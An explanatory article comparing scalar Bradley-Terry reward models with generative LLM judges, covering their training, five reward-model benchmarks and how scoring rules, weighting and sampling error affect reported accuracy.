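# Benchmark accuracy of generative judges and Bradley-Terry reward models

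## The two kinds of reward model and how each picks a winner

A reward model is a machine-learning model that rates the answers of a language model. Developers need such ratings because no simple program can check the answers to most requests, such as a request to summarize a meeting, and human readers are slow and expensive. Nearly all reward models are themselves language models adapted to the task, and they come in two main designs. A scalar reward model outputs a single number for each answer, while a generative judge writes its verdict as text, often after some reasoning. Since about 2024, researchers have used benchmarks to find out which design picks the better answer more often, and on which kinds of task.

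Training is the best-known use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model under training writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an optimiser changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is like the points when a program learns a video game, but developers learn this reward from human preferences instead of finding it fixed in the environment, as Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In best-of-N sampling, which changes no weights, the language model writes N answers to the same prompt and the user sees only the one with the highest rating. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also lists filtering training data as a use. For evaluation, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) uses strong language models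 in place of the human raters who compare chatbots, and much of the later work on generative judges starts from its prompts.

Both designs usually learn from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one labelled better ("chosen") and the other worse ("rejected"). The label may come from a human annotator, a stronger language model, or a check against a known solution. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung et al., 2024) gives a simple pair that can illustrate both designs. The user asks for the names of two animal species that live in the ocean. Answer A is "Dolphin and shark." Answer B is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." The paper counts A as better because B, though fuller, names three animals instead of two. A reward model gets the pair right if it ranks A above B. Its accuracy on a benchmark is the share of items on which it ranks the labelled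 best answer first.

### Scores from comparisons: the Bradley-Terry model

A preference label records which answer won. It does not record by how much, or whether either answer was any good. To get from wins to scores, developers borrow a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength p, greater than zero, and sets the probability that item i beats item j at

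p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)).

An item three times as strong as its rival therefore wins three times in four. If one writes each strength as p = e^r, where the score r may be any number, positive or negative, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ, also called the sigmoid, turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half.

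The Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change them, so a score of 1.8 means nothing by itself. Training doesn't put scores for different prompts on a common scale either, because each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt. The formula also assumes that each answer has a single strength, whatever it is compared with. This rules out circular preferences, because if A scores above B and B above C, A must score above C. Human preferences can be circular, and so can the verdicts of a judge that compares two answers at a time, which is why Mahan and colleagues present their judge as the more general model of preference. It is less clear whether this generality is useful, because circular verdicts can leave best-of-N without a winner.

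To train the model, developers look for the weights that make the labels in the dataset most probable. This amounts to minimising, on average over all pairs, the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Some papers, Malik and colleagues among them, write it as log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen))), which is the same quantity.

An ordinary language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes an internal state, a long list of numbers, for each one. Its last layer normally converts that state into probabilities for the next token. A scalar reward model replaces this layer with a linear layer, the scalar head, which converts the state into a score. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) writes the score as r = hW, where h is the internal state at the end token, a vector of d numbers, and W is a column of d weights. The head multiplies each number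 in h by its weight and adds up the products. It uses the end token because each state in these models draws only on the text up to that point, so only the last one draws on the whole prompt and answer. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that the model also computes outputs at the earlier tokens, but the standard recipe discards them.

Suppose a scalar model scores two answers to the ocean question separately, giving A 1.8 and B 0.6 (invented numbers). The difference is 1.2, so the implied probability that A beats B is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)), or about 0.77. If A is the labelled winner, the loss is −log 0.77, or about 0.26. If the scores were swapped, the probability of the labelled outcome would be 0.23 and the loss would be 1.46. Accuracy depends only on the sign of the difference, so a margin of 0.01 in favour of A counts the same as a margin of 10.

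The size of the margin does matter in training. A pair's effect on the weights is proportional to 1 − σ(difference), which is 0.23 in the first case and 0.77 in the second. This factor is 0.5 for a tie and rises towards 1 as the model becomes more confident in the wrong answer, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) is not quite right to describe the effect as largest for pairs with similar scores. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have almost no effect, and training concentrates on the rest.

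### The generative judge

A generative judge keeps the layer that predicts tokens and gives its verdict as text. Many later papers adapt the prompt that Zheng and colleagues wrote for MT-Bench. The prompt instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, lists factors such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail, and then gives the user's question and the two answers. The model writes a short explanation and ends with A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie. A few lines of code then extract the letter.

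A generative judge doesn't have to explain its verdict. Mahan and colleagues also train one that gives only a verdict, and they read its preference from the probabilities it assigns to the two possible verdict tokens. Such a judge does hardly more reasoning than a scalar model. It differs mainly in that it takes both answers as input at once and keeps its original output layer.

Two judges built from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model disagree on the ocean pair. The first is a prompted judge, a general-purpose model given instructions but no training for the task. It goes through the list of factors, rates B more comprehensive and detailed, and picks B. The second is a trained judge, which Mahan and colleagues fine-tuned on preference data. It also writes that A lacks depth, but it adds that the question asks for two species and B names three, and it picks A. The prompted judge's error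 can be traced to its instructions, which list depth and detail among the things to consider. A scalar model with the same fault would have given B a slightly higher score, with no reasoning to show why.

Preference data supply the verdict token to predict but no reasoning to copy, so it is harder to train a judge to reason than to give only a verdict. Mahan and colleagues had the model write its own explanations for labelled pairs, then trained it to make explanations whose verdicts matched the label more probable relative to those whose verdicts did not. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) had another language model write explanations for school mathematics problems using a reference solution, and kept those that reached the right verdict.

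Reasoning judges are trained judges that write a long chain of reasoning before the verdict. Developers usually train them by reinforcement learning, with a program that compares the verdict with the label and rewards the judge accordingly. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the judge first writes principles for the case at hand, then critiques the answers, then scores them. Its reward is +1 if the labelled best answer scores strictly highest and −1 if it does not. Such a scheme doesn't grade the reasoning, so a bad argument that reaches the right verdict receives the same reward on that occasion as a good one. The difference between an ordinary trained judge and a reasoning judge is a matter of degree, and papers draw the line in different places.

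### One answer or two, one sample or many

The MT-Bench prompt uses pairwise judging, in which the model compares two answers in one prompt. In pointwise judging, the model scores each answer alone, and the higher score wins. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, gives "Response 1 is better than Response 2" as a typical pairwise verdict and "The score of this response is 3 out of 5" as a typical pointwise one. Standard scalar reward models are pointwise by construction, but a generative judge can work either way. Zhang and colleagues ask their pointwise judge whether a solution is correct and use the probability of the token "Yes" as the score, which gives a finer scale than a yes-or-no answer.

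Zheng and colleagues note that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. Eight answers make 28 pairs but need only eight separate scores. However, a judge that sees one answer at a time may miss a small difference that a direct comparison would reveal, and a judge's absolute scores tend to be less stable than its comparisons. The categories can also overlap. Liu and colleagues call their judge pointwise because it gives each answer its own score from 1 to 10, yet it reads all the answers in a single prompt.

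Judges that write text can also improve on their first judgment through voting@k, which means sampling k judgments and combining them. The same judge can give different explanations and verdicts for the same prompt, because a language model normally picks each token partly at random. Mahan and colleagues take the majority verdict of 32 judgments. Zhang and colleagues average the probability of "Yes" over 32 explanations, and Liu and colleagues add up the scores. Adding scores also makes ties rarer, because the sums cover a wider range than single marks out of ten.

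How votes are combined can change the winner. Suppose a judge scores the ocean pair three times, giving A and B 7 and 6 twice, then 4 and 9. A wins the majority vote two to one, but B has the higher total, 21 to 18. *PaTaRM* (2025) criticizes majority voting in general for leaving out ties and ignoring fine distinctions. If the scores are added up instead, one outlier can outweigh the other two samples. A scalar model gains little from repeated scoring because it returns the same number each time for the same text.

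### Hybrids

Several systems combine features of both designs. The best known, from *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024), keeps both output layers. It writes a critique of one answer, then a scalar head reads the prompt, answer and critique and outputs a score. The head is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The first critiques come from a much larger Llama model, but Ankner and colleagues replace them with the smaller model's own critiques before training the head, because those are what the head will read in use. Since the critiques vary from sample to sample, this kind of scalar score can be averaged.

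*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines the designs differently. Its model first gives a verdict in a single token, A or B. If the two letters have similar probabilities and other tokens also receive substantial probability, the system adds the word "tie" to the prompt, which triggers a written chain of reasoning. Otherwise the quick verdict stands. This saves computation, since written reasoning takes hundreds of tokens while a scalar score takes one pass.

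### Why the designs might differ

The usual argument for judges is that they can do more work before reaching a verdict. A scalar model runs the text through its layers only once, in a single forward pass, and must do any checking within that pass. Ankner and colleagues hypothesize that this limits scalar models because, unlike judges, they cannot write down an intermediate result and build on it.

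In an example from Zhang and colleagues, Tim cancels a 60-dollar cable package and takes Netflix for 10 dollars, plus a bundle of two other services that normally cost 10 dollars each, at a 20 per cent discount. A proposed solution overlooks the word "each", prices the bundle at 8 dollars and concludes that Tim saves 42. A one-pass model gave this solution a score of 0.999 out of 1. The generative judge worked out that the bundle costs 16 dollars, so that Tim saves 34, and gave the solution an average score of 0.0015. The one-pass model had learned from right-or-wrong labels rather than Bradley-Terry pairs, but like a Bradley-Terry model it had to score the solution without first writing out any reasoning. The example shows how reasoning can help, but Zhang and colleagues developed the judge and selected the example, so it can't be used to estimate how often reasoning helps.

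A judge that can reason may not use that ability well. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 could accept a wrong answer to an elementary problem that it solved correctly when asked separately, because the answers in the prompt misled it. In a small test of ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted the wrong answer 14 times out of 20. Asking it to reason step by step reduced this to 6, and giving it a reference solution reduced it to 3. On questions of taste or tone there may be nothing to work out, and a model trained on many thousands of human choices could well do better than one that reasons. The Bradley-Terry loss trains a scalar model to rank answers as the labels do, whereas a prompted judge follows criteria from its prompt and general training.

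A pairwise judge's verdict may also depend on which answer comes first. A scalar model does not have this weakness, because it never sees the two answers together. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced similar answers, and showed each pair to judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65 per cent of cases. Claude-v1 did so in 24 per cent, mostly because it favoured whichever answer came first. These models date from 2023, and the similarity of the answers made the test hard. A common remedy is to judge twice with the order reversed and call a tie if the verdicts conflict, so a judge's benchmark score depends partly on how order and ties are handled. Written reasoning does not reliably fix the problem, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that pairwise judges showed fewer extreme swings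 between the two orders when they gave their verdict without reasoning first.

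## What the five benchmarks measure and how they are scored

Most comparisons of scalar reward models with generative judges use one or more of five benchmarks. The first, *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), draws largely on existing datasets. Three more followed in October 2024. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models notice small errors and ignore style. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) contains response pairs meant to be difficult for strong judges. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), combines human votes with questions whose answers a program can check. RewardBench 2 (Malik and colleagues, 2025) uses mostly new prompts. Several papers also average in a sixth benchmark, *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which covers more than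 49 real-world scenarios with pairwise and best-of-N tests.

The chance level in the table is the score that a model would get by guessing.

| Benchmark | Categories and number of items | Main source of labels | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat 358, Chat Hard 456, Safety 740, Reasoning 1,431 | Existing datasets, with human checks | 50% |
| RM-Bench | Chat 129, Safety 441, Maths 529, Code 228 | Planted errors, known answers, unit tests | 50% |
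| JudgeBench | Knowledge 154, Reasoning 98, Maths 56, Coding 42 | Known answers, unit tests | 50%, but 25% for a judge that guesses afresh in each order |
| PPE, human preference | 16,038 pairs | Users' votes | 50% |
| PPE, correctness | 2,555 prompts, about 500 from each of five benchmarks | Known answers, automatic checks | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | Factuality 475, Precise Instruction Following 160, Maths 183, Safety 450, Focus 495, Ties 102 | Differs by category | 25%, except Ties |

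### Items and labels

In RewardBench's Chat category, the chosen answer usually comes from a much stronger model than the rejected one, for instance GPT-4 Turbo against the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca. In most Chat Hard pairs, the rejected answer reads well but responds to a slightly different request. In Safety, the better answer is a refusal if the request is dangerous and a helpful reply if it only sounds dangerous. Reasoning has 984 programming items and 447 mathematics items. A typical programming item pairs a working function with a buggy copy that often differs by only one or two tokens.

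The original RewardBench score includes a fifth section, Prior Sets, with about 17,200 pairs from older preference datasets. Lambert and colleagues give it half weight, partly because the labels are noisy. They note that accuracy on this kind of data reaches at most 60 to 70 per cent because annotators disagree so often.

JudgeBench labels answers by correctness rather than opinion. Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4o hard questions with known answers, sampled several attempts at each, and kept the questions with both right and wrong attempts. Each pair contains one of each. A typical item is a university-level examination question with up to ten options, followed by two worked answers that end in different options. The same model wrote both answers, so they share a style, and right and wrong answers have almost the same average length (562 and 561 tokens). An appendix to the paper gives 46 mathematics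 pairs, but the correct number must be 56, because that brings the total to the stated 350 and a reported score such as 66.07 per cent corresponds to a whole number of pairs out of 56 but not out of 46.

This method puts the model that wrote the answers at a disadvantage. On a second set of 270 pairs, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude's accuracy as a judge was 44.8 per cent, compared with 64.3 per cent on the GPT-4o pairs. The Claude pairs were somewhat harder for all the judges, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only about three points. A JudgeBench score for GPT-4o therefore understates how well it judges other models' answers.

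The correctness half of PPE applies the same idea on a larger scale. Frick and colleagues took prompts from five established benchmarks covering general knowledge, competition mathematics, science, programming and instruction following. Four models each answered the prompts 32 times, and the researchers mainly kept prompts on which 10 to 90 per cent of the attempts were correct. A typical item is a mathematics problem with 32 attempts by one small model. To compute the accuracy score, they draw five pairs of attempts from each prompt, with one correct and one incorrect attempt in each pair.

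The other half of PPE uses human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models. A typical item contains one user's request, two answers and that user's vote. The votes come from 6,120 people writing in more than 121 languages. Accuracy excludes votes for a tie. A perfect score is unrealistic because another user might well have voted the other way, and this also narrows the range of scores. Malik and colleagues tested 17 of their own scalar models. Apart from three very poor ones, the models ranged from 49.8 to 72.6 per cent on RewardBench 2 but only from 59.5 to 63.5 per cent on the PPE votes.

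Those three poor models also inflate the apparent agreement between benchmarks, which agree more on which models are bad than on which of the decent ones is best. Malik and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between RewardBench 2 and the PPE votes, where 1 would mean the scores rise and fall exactly in step. Without the three models, the correlation calculated from the paper's published scores is only 0.46. The correlation between RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench drops less, from 0.96 to 0.78.

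RewardBench 2 uses a different check in each category. For Factuality, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to agree on which answer was accurate. For Precise Instruction Following, programs test constraints such as "Answer without the letter u". In Focus, as in the trick pairs in RewardBench, the rejected answers respond to altered versions of the prompt. In mathematics, a majority vote among models proposed the correct answer, and the researchers then verified every item by hand. A typical mathematics item asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The chosen answer calls it acute and scalene. All three rejected answers call it obtuse, and two of them justify this by claiming that 80° is more than 90°.

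### Clues that have nothing to do with quality

The mathematics items in RewardBench can accidentally favour trained models over prompted judges. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the chosen solutions put the final result in a box, using a typesetting command, while the rejected ones put it after the heading "Answer". Any model trained on similar pairs, whether a scalar model or a trained judge, can learn to pick the right solution by this formatting without following the mathematics. A prompted judge has no particular reason to prefer the box, so the flaw probably matters most when researchers compare trained scalar models with prompted judges. Contamination may add to the effect, since many developers train on the dataset these items come from.

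Wang and colleagues also object that GPT-4 labelled some Chat Hard items, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. This labelling presumably favours GPT-4 as a judge too. The labels in the Factuality category of RewardBench 2 may also favour judges from the GPT and Claude families, although requiring two models to agree should reduce any such bias.

Chat Hard should also put judges at a disadvantage, because 319 of its 456 items come from the adversarial parts of LLMBar, a dataset designed to fool language models acting as judges. But these items fooled scalar models too. Starling-RM-34B, for example, scored 91 per cent on the ordinary LLMBar items and 31 per cent on the largest adversarial part. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, so something about the wrong answers must have raised their scores.

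RM-Bench measures how much a model's preferences depend on the length and formatting of answers. Each prompt has three versions of the chosen answer and three of the rejected one: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings, bold type and lists. Each chosen version is compared with each rejected version, for nine comparisons per prompt. In the three normal comparisons, the styles match. In the three easy ones, the chosen answer is longer or more heavily formatted, and in the three hard ones, the rejected answer is. A model that always preferred the more elaborate answer, and guessed when the styles matched, would score 100 per cent on easy comparisons, 50 on normal and 0 on hard, or 50 overall.

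One item concerns Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer says that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and the rejected answer differs only in saying "entanglement". A scalar model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, so it got the normal comparison right by 0.01. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong answer's score to 4.66, and the model got the hard comparison wrong. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the best scalar models of 2024, showed the same weakness across the benchmark. It scored 89.0 per cent on easy comparisons, 74.7 on normal and 46.6 on hard, for an overall average of 70.1.

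The hard condition could in principle favour judges. People often prefer long, well-formatted answers, and a scalar model trained on their choices can learn the same preference, whereas a developer can tell a judge to disregard length. But a judge trained on the same choices may learn the preference too, so a low score on the hard condition may reflect the training data more than the design. How much this preference lowers accuracy also depends on the benchmark. In PPE, a baseline that rates answers by verbosity alone was right on only 31 per cent of the programming pairs.

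RM-Bench reports in its text that 183 chat prompts passed human checking, but its table of statistics lists 129. The table's figure, used above, gives a total of 1,327 prompts.

### Judging in both orders

Tan and colleagues show each JudgeBench pair to the judge twice, once in each order, to guard against order effects. The judge gets the pair right if it picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and calls a tie once. Conflicting verdicts and double ties count as errors.

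This rule changes what a score of 50 per cent means. A scalar model with no ability to identify the correct answer will still be right about half the time, since order doesn't affect its scores. A judge that guesses at random each time will pick the correct answer in both orders in only about 25 per cent of cases, and one that always picks the first answer will score zero. A judge that can't identify the correct answer can expect 50 per cent only if its verdicts are consistent, for example because it prefers answers with more equations. GPT-4o with a simple prompt scored 50.9 per cent, about twice what a judge guessing afresh each time would score, so Tan and colleagues are too harsh in describing it as no better than random guessing.

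Some trained judges scored far below 50 per cent for reasons mostly unrelated to their judgement. PandaLM, a 7-billion-parameter judge from 2023, scored 13.1 per cent. Of its 700 verdicts, 479 were ties, and Tan and colleagues had to cut off the beginnings of many answers to fit its short context window. A version of another judge, Prometheus 2, gave no readable verdict in more than 200 of 700 cases.

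The rule can account for a whole gap between the designs. The Skywork team released both a scalar model and a trained judge built on Llama 3.1 8B. On JudgeBench the scalar model scored 62.3 per cent and the judge 53.4, a difference of nine points. The judge never called a tie, and its published figures imply that it was right in both orders on 187 pairs, wrong in both on 97, and inconsistent on 66. If each verdict counts separately, the judge was right in

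(2 × 187 + 66) / 700 = 62.9 per cent

of cases, slightly more often than the scalar model. The two models learned from different data, so this is not a matched comparison, but it shows how much depends on the treatment of inconsistent pairs.

Which figure is fairer depends on how the judge is used. A developer who asks the judge once, with the answers in random order, can expect it to be right 62.9 per cent of the time. In PPE, Frick and colleagues also shuffle the two answers and ask once. If a verdict that changes with the order is useless, 53.4 per cent is the fairer figure, though asking in both orders shows which verdicts are unreliable.

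### One answer in four, and ties

In five of its six categories, RewardBench 2 presents one correct answer and three wrong ones, and a model must rank the correct one above all the others. This produces lower scores than comparing one pair at a time. A model that got each comparison right 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would win all three on only 0.8³, or 51 per cent, of items. Real errors tend to occur together, so the actual figure would be higher. On average, models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, and some of that drop comes from the format rather than from harder questions.

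Malik and colleagues try two prompts on each judge and report the better result. With one, the judge sees all four answers and picks the best. With the other, it rates each answer alone from 1 to 10. If the correct answer ties for the top rating, the judge gets half a point for a two-way tie, a third for a three-way tie and a quarter if all four tie. Judges often give several answers the same rating, so this rule affects their scores.

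Malik and colleagues chose this procedure because researchers have not settled how best to prompt a judge. The choice is defensible, but it gives every judge two attempts at the test, while a scalar model gets one. The safety filters of commercial models may also have blocked some of the Safety items, which would put those judges at a small disadvantage.

The Ties category has prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Its score combines two conditions. Every correct answer must score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers must be larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored correct answers. The score is meant to favor reward models that have no strong preference between red and green but clearly prefer either to a wrong answer.

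Suppose a scalar model scores the seven correct colours between 2.2 and 3.0, and its highest-scored wrong answer, brown, at 1.0 (invented numbers). The model meets both conditions, because every correct colour beats brown and the gap between brown and the lowest-scored correct colour (1.2) is larger than the spread among the correct colours (0.8). If violet had scored only 1.5, it would still have beaten brown, but the model would have failed the second condition, with a gap of 0.5 and a spread of 1.5. A judge that rates answers in whole numbers can pass this test more easily, by giving every correct colour 10 and brown 1. But it loses points in the other categories, where its coarse scale produces ties and tied answers split the credit.

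### Adding up the categories

An overall score depends on how much weight each category gets, and changing the weights can reverse a ranking. The table below compares two models on JudgeBench. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M is a scalar model from 2025, and its scores are those reported by its developers. o3-mini is an OpenAI reasoning model from the same year, which Tan and colleagues used as a prompted judge at its "high" reasoning setting. The numbers of correct items are calculated from the percentages.

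| Category | Items | Skywork-Reward-V2 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 154 | 79.9% (123 correct) | 67.5% (104 correct) |
| Reasoning | 98 | 78.6% (77) | 89.8% (88) |
| Maths | 56 | 89.3% (50) | 87.5% (49) |
| Coding | 42 | 85.7% (36) | 100% (42) |
| **Average of the four categories** | | **83.4%** | **86.2%** |
| **Average over all items** | 350 | **81.7% (286)** | **80.9% (283)** |

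The judge leads by almost three points if the four categories are weighted equally, but the scalar model leads by just under one point if the 350 items are. Coding makes up 12 per cent of the items but a quarter of the equal-category average, so in that average one coding item counts as much as 3.7 knowledge items. Neither method is wrong, but Tan and colleagues weight items equally, so a paper that averages the four category scores will report a different winner from the same results.

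RewardBench 2 weights its six categories equally, so an item in Ties counts almost five times as much as one in Focus. RewardBench gives mathematics and programming equal weight within Reasoning, although it has more than twice as many programming items. Its overall score also depends on whether the Prior Sets section is included. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, the top scalar model in the original RewardBench paper, scored 89.0 with Prior Sets and would have scored 90.8 without it. The best Prometheus 2 judge had no Prior Sets result, so its 75.3 averages the other four sections. On those four sections, the published gap of 13.7 points between the two models would have been 15.5.

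### Sampling error

Even with fixed rules, a score depends on which questions happen to be in the benchmark. If a model has a true accuracy p on questions of a certain kind, its score on n independent questions will vary around p with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n).

About 95 per cent of scores fall within two standard errors of the true value. For an accuracy of 80 per cent on all 350 JudgeBench items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 350), or 2.1 percentage points, so the score could easily be four points too high or too low. For the same accuracy on the 42 coding items, the standard error is 6.2 points and the margin is about twelve. The formula does not work for a perfect score, because it gives a standard error of zero. A judge with a true accuracy of 93 per cent would still get all 42 items right about one time in twenty.

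A test by Tan and colleagues is consistent with this. They enlarged the knowledge category from 154 pairs to 770 and retested six models. The ranking stayed the same, but scores moved by up to 4.3 points, close to the standard error of 4.0 points for 154 items at 50 per cent accuracy.

When two models answer the same items, only the items on which they differ affect the comparison. If they differ on d of n items, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is roughly √d / n. The counts in the table show that Skywork-Reward-V2 and o3-mini must have differed on at least 37 items: 19 knowledge, 11 reasoning, 1 mathematics and 6 coding. The standard error is then at least 1.7 points, about twice Skywork-Reward-V2's overall lead, so on this evidence the two are level.

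Leaving contamination aside, the evidence that each model is better at a different kind of question is stronger than the evidence that either is better overall. The scalar model leads by 12.3 points in knowledge, which is about 2.5 standard errors, and the judge leads by 11.2 points in reasoning, which is a little over 2, even if one treats the two sets of scores as independent.

Larger benchmarks reduce the standard error, but by less than their size suggests when small categories get equal weight. For a strong model on RewardBench 2, the overall standard error is about 1.2 points despite the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, because the Ties, Precise Instruction Following and mathematics categories are small. On the PPE votes, it is about 0.4 points. The nine comparisons RM-Bench makes for each prompt are not independent, so they add less information than nine separate prompts would.

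### Why one model has several scores

Published scores for the same model on the same benchmark often differ by more than sampling error can explain. For judges, the prompt is a common reason. Frick and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 on the PPE correctness pairs with two prompts. With the Arena-Hard prompt, which instructs the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two candidates, it was right 68 per cent of the time and came second among 16 entries. With the Alpaca prompt, it was right 59 per cent of the time and came near the bottom. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o scored almost six points higher with the Arena-Hard prompt than with a simple request for a verdict.

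A reasoning model's score also depends on its reasoning effort setting. On JudgeBench, o3-mini scored 70.6, 76.6 and 80.9 per cent at low, medium and high effort, so a paper that reports a score for "o3-mini" without the setting leaves an uncertainty of about ten points. Papers also differ in whether they take one judgment or combine many with voting@k, and in how they handle ties, reversed verdicts and replies that a program can't parse.

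Scalar models have fewer settings, and their scores vary less. But developers release new versions under similar names. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and its version 0.2 differ by only half a point overall on RewardBench 2 but by three points in Factuality and in mathematics. Even within one paper, Malik and colleagues list one of their scalar models at 42.0 on RewardBench 2 in one table and 41.4 in another.

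## One 8-billion-parameter model trained both ways

It is hard to learn much about the two designs by comparing released models, because prompts, tie rules and model versions also affect scores. A matched comparison removes most of these differences. Mahan and colleagues ran an early one in October 2024. They started every model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and made the comparison twice, once with general data and once with data on mathematics, code and logic. Each time, they trained all the models on the same preference pairs. They then tested each model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on RewardBench, which has a different kind of pair.

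### How the models learn

The Bradley-Terry model is the ordinary scalar design, which scores each answer separately. PairRM, a 2023 design, also outputs numbers but reads the two answers together. The answer-only judge reads both answers and immediately outputs the letter A or B.

The answer-only judge's training is closer to the Bradley-Terry method than it looks. Before choosing a token, a language model gives every token a raw score, called a logit. If Z(A) and Z(B) are the logits of the two letters, and one ignores all other tokens, the loss for a pair in which A is better is

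−log σ(Z(A) − Z(B)).

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) point out in *GRAM* that this is the Bradley-Terry loss with logits in place of scores. Each logit depends on both answers, whereas a scalar head scores one answer at a time and has to be learned from scratch.

The reasoning judges learn from explanations they write themselves, by a method called STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner). Mahan and colleagues split the data into three parts and train in three rounds. In each round, the current model writes explanations and verdicts for the pairs in one part. STaR-SFT keeps the explanations that led to the right verdict and fine-tunes the model to reproduce them. STaR-DPO also uses the failures. It takes a judgment w with the right verdict and a judgment l with the wrong one, and minimises

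−log σ(β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)]).

Here π(w) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the whole text of w, π₀(w) is the same probability under a fixed reference model, and β is a constant, equal to 1 in these runs. This is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to two judgments of the same pair of answers instead of two answers to the same prompt.

### Results with general training data

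The general dataset, UltraFeedback, has 61,000 pairs. Before training, Llama picked the better answer in 52.3 per cent of held-out pairs when it answered at once and in 67.8 per cent when it reasoned first. After training, the Bradley-Terry model, PairRM and the answer-only judge scored between 73 and 74 per cent. STaR-DPO, which reasons first, scored 73.9 per cent, so reasoning gave no advantage on data like that used in training.

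STaR-SFT stayed at 67.4 per cent, probably because it trains only on explanations that the model already tends to write. Keeping explanations whenever the verdict is right also lets some bad ones through. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' critiques with those of human annotators and found that one 7-billion-parameter reasoning judge had written a flawed critique in 44 per cent of the cases where its verdict was right. STaR-DPO uses the same filter, but it can learn what separates successful judgments from unsuccessful ones.

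On RewardBench, STaR-DPO scored 81.9 per cent and the answer-only judge scored 78.9. Both beat the Bradley-Terry model and PairRM. The untrained model scored 77.8 when it reasoned first, though the paper also gives 75.2.

Most of STaR-DPO's lead over the answer-only judge came from Safety. It scored 91.0 per cent there, against 81.8 for PairRM, the best of the models that do not reason, so it led the answer-only judge by at least 9.2 points. If the four categories have equal weight, that accounts for at least 2.3 of the 3.0 points overall. The two judges scored about the same in the other three categories, which is surprising if reasoning is meant to help with checking calculations and code. UltraFeedback deals mainly with following instructions, but Llama's developers had already trained it to recognise dangerous requests. A judge that reasons in words can perhaps use that earlier training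 more easily than a model trained to give a preference directly.

### Results with mathematics, code and logic

UltraInteract, the specialised dataset, contains multi-turn problems. The explicit reward models, which output a preference without explaining it, reached about 94 per cent accuracy on held-out pairs. STaR-DPO reached 90.2 per cent and the untrained model 68.8 per cent.

The order was very different in RewardBench's Reasoning category. STaR-DPO scored 87.2 per cent, the untrained judge 76.6 and the answer-only judge 70.8. The Bradley-Terry model scored below 50, worse than guessing, so it must have learned something from UltraInteract that led it to favour the worse responses.

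An analysis by Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, helps to explain how this can happen. If training changes only the scalar head, one step of training on a pair changes the score of a new answer in proportion to

h(new) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected)),

where h is the model's internal state at the end of an answer, and the dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the products. A new answer gains if its internal state is more like that of the chosen answer than that of the rejected one, whatever the reason for the likeness. If the correct solutions in UltraInteract happened to share a format with the wrong ones in RewardBench, the model would prefer the wrong ones. The boxed results in RewardBench's mathematics items might be involved, but that is a guess.

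Scalar models are not always so brittle. In one experiment, Razin and colleagues trained them on a few fixed phrases of agreement and disagreement, and the models then ranked paraphrases of those phrases correctly every time.

On the rest of RewardBench, the untrained judge scored highest, at 78.0 per cent. STaR-DPO scored 75.0 per cent, and the explicit reward models did poorly. Narrow training data thus made every trained model worse outside the subject it was trained on, but STaR-DPO's score fell the least.

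### Do judges generalise better?

Mahan and colleagues conclude that their judges match Bradley-Terry models on in-distribution data and beat them by 10 to 45 per cent on out-of-distribution data. The 45 per cent figure presumably comes from the runs trained on UltraInteract, in which the Bradley-Terry model did worse than chance. UltraInteract covers only mathematics, code and logic. Few developers would train a general reward model on those subjects alone, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary use.

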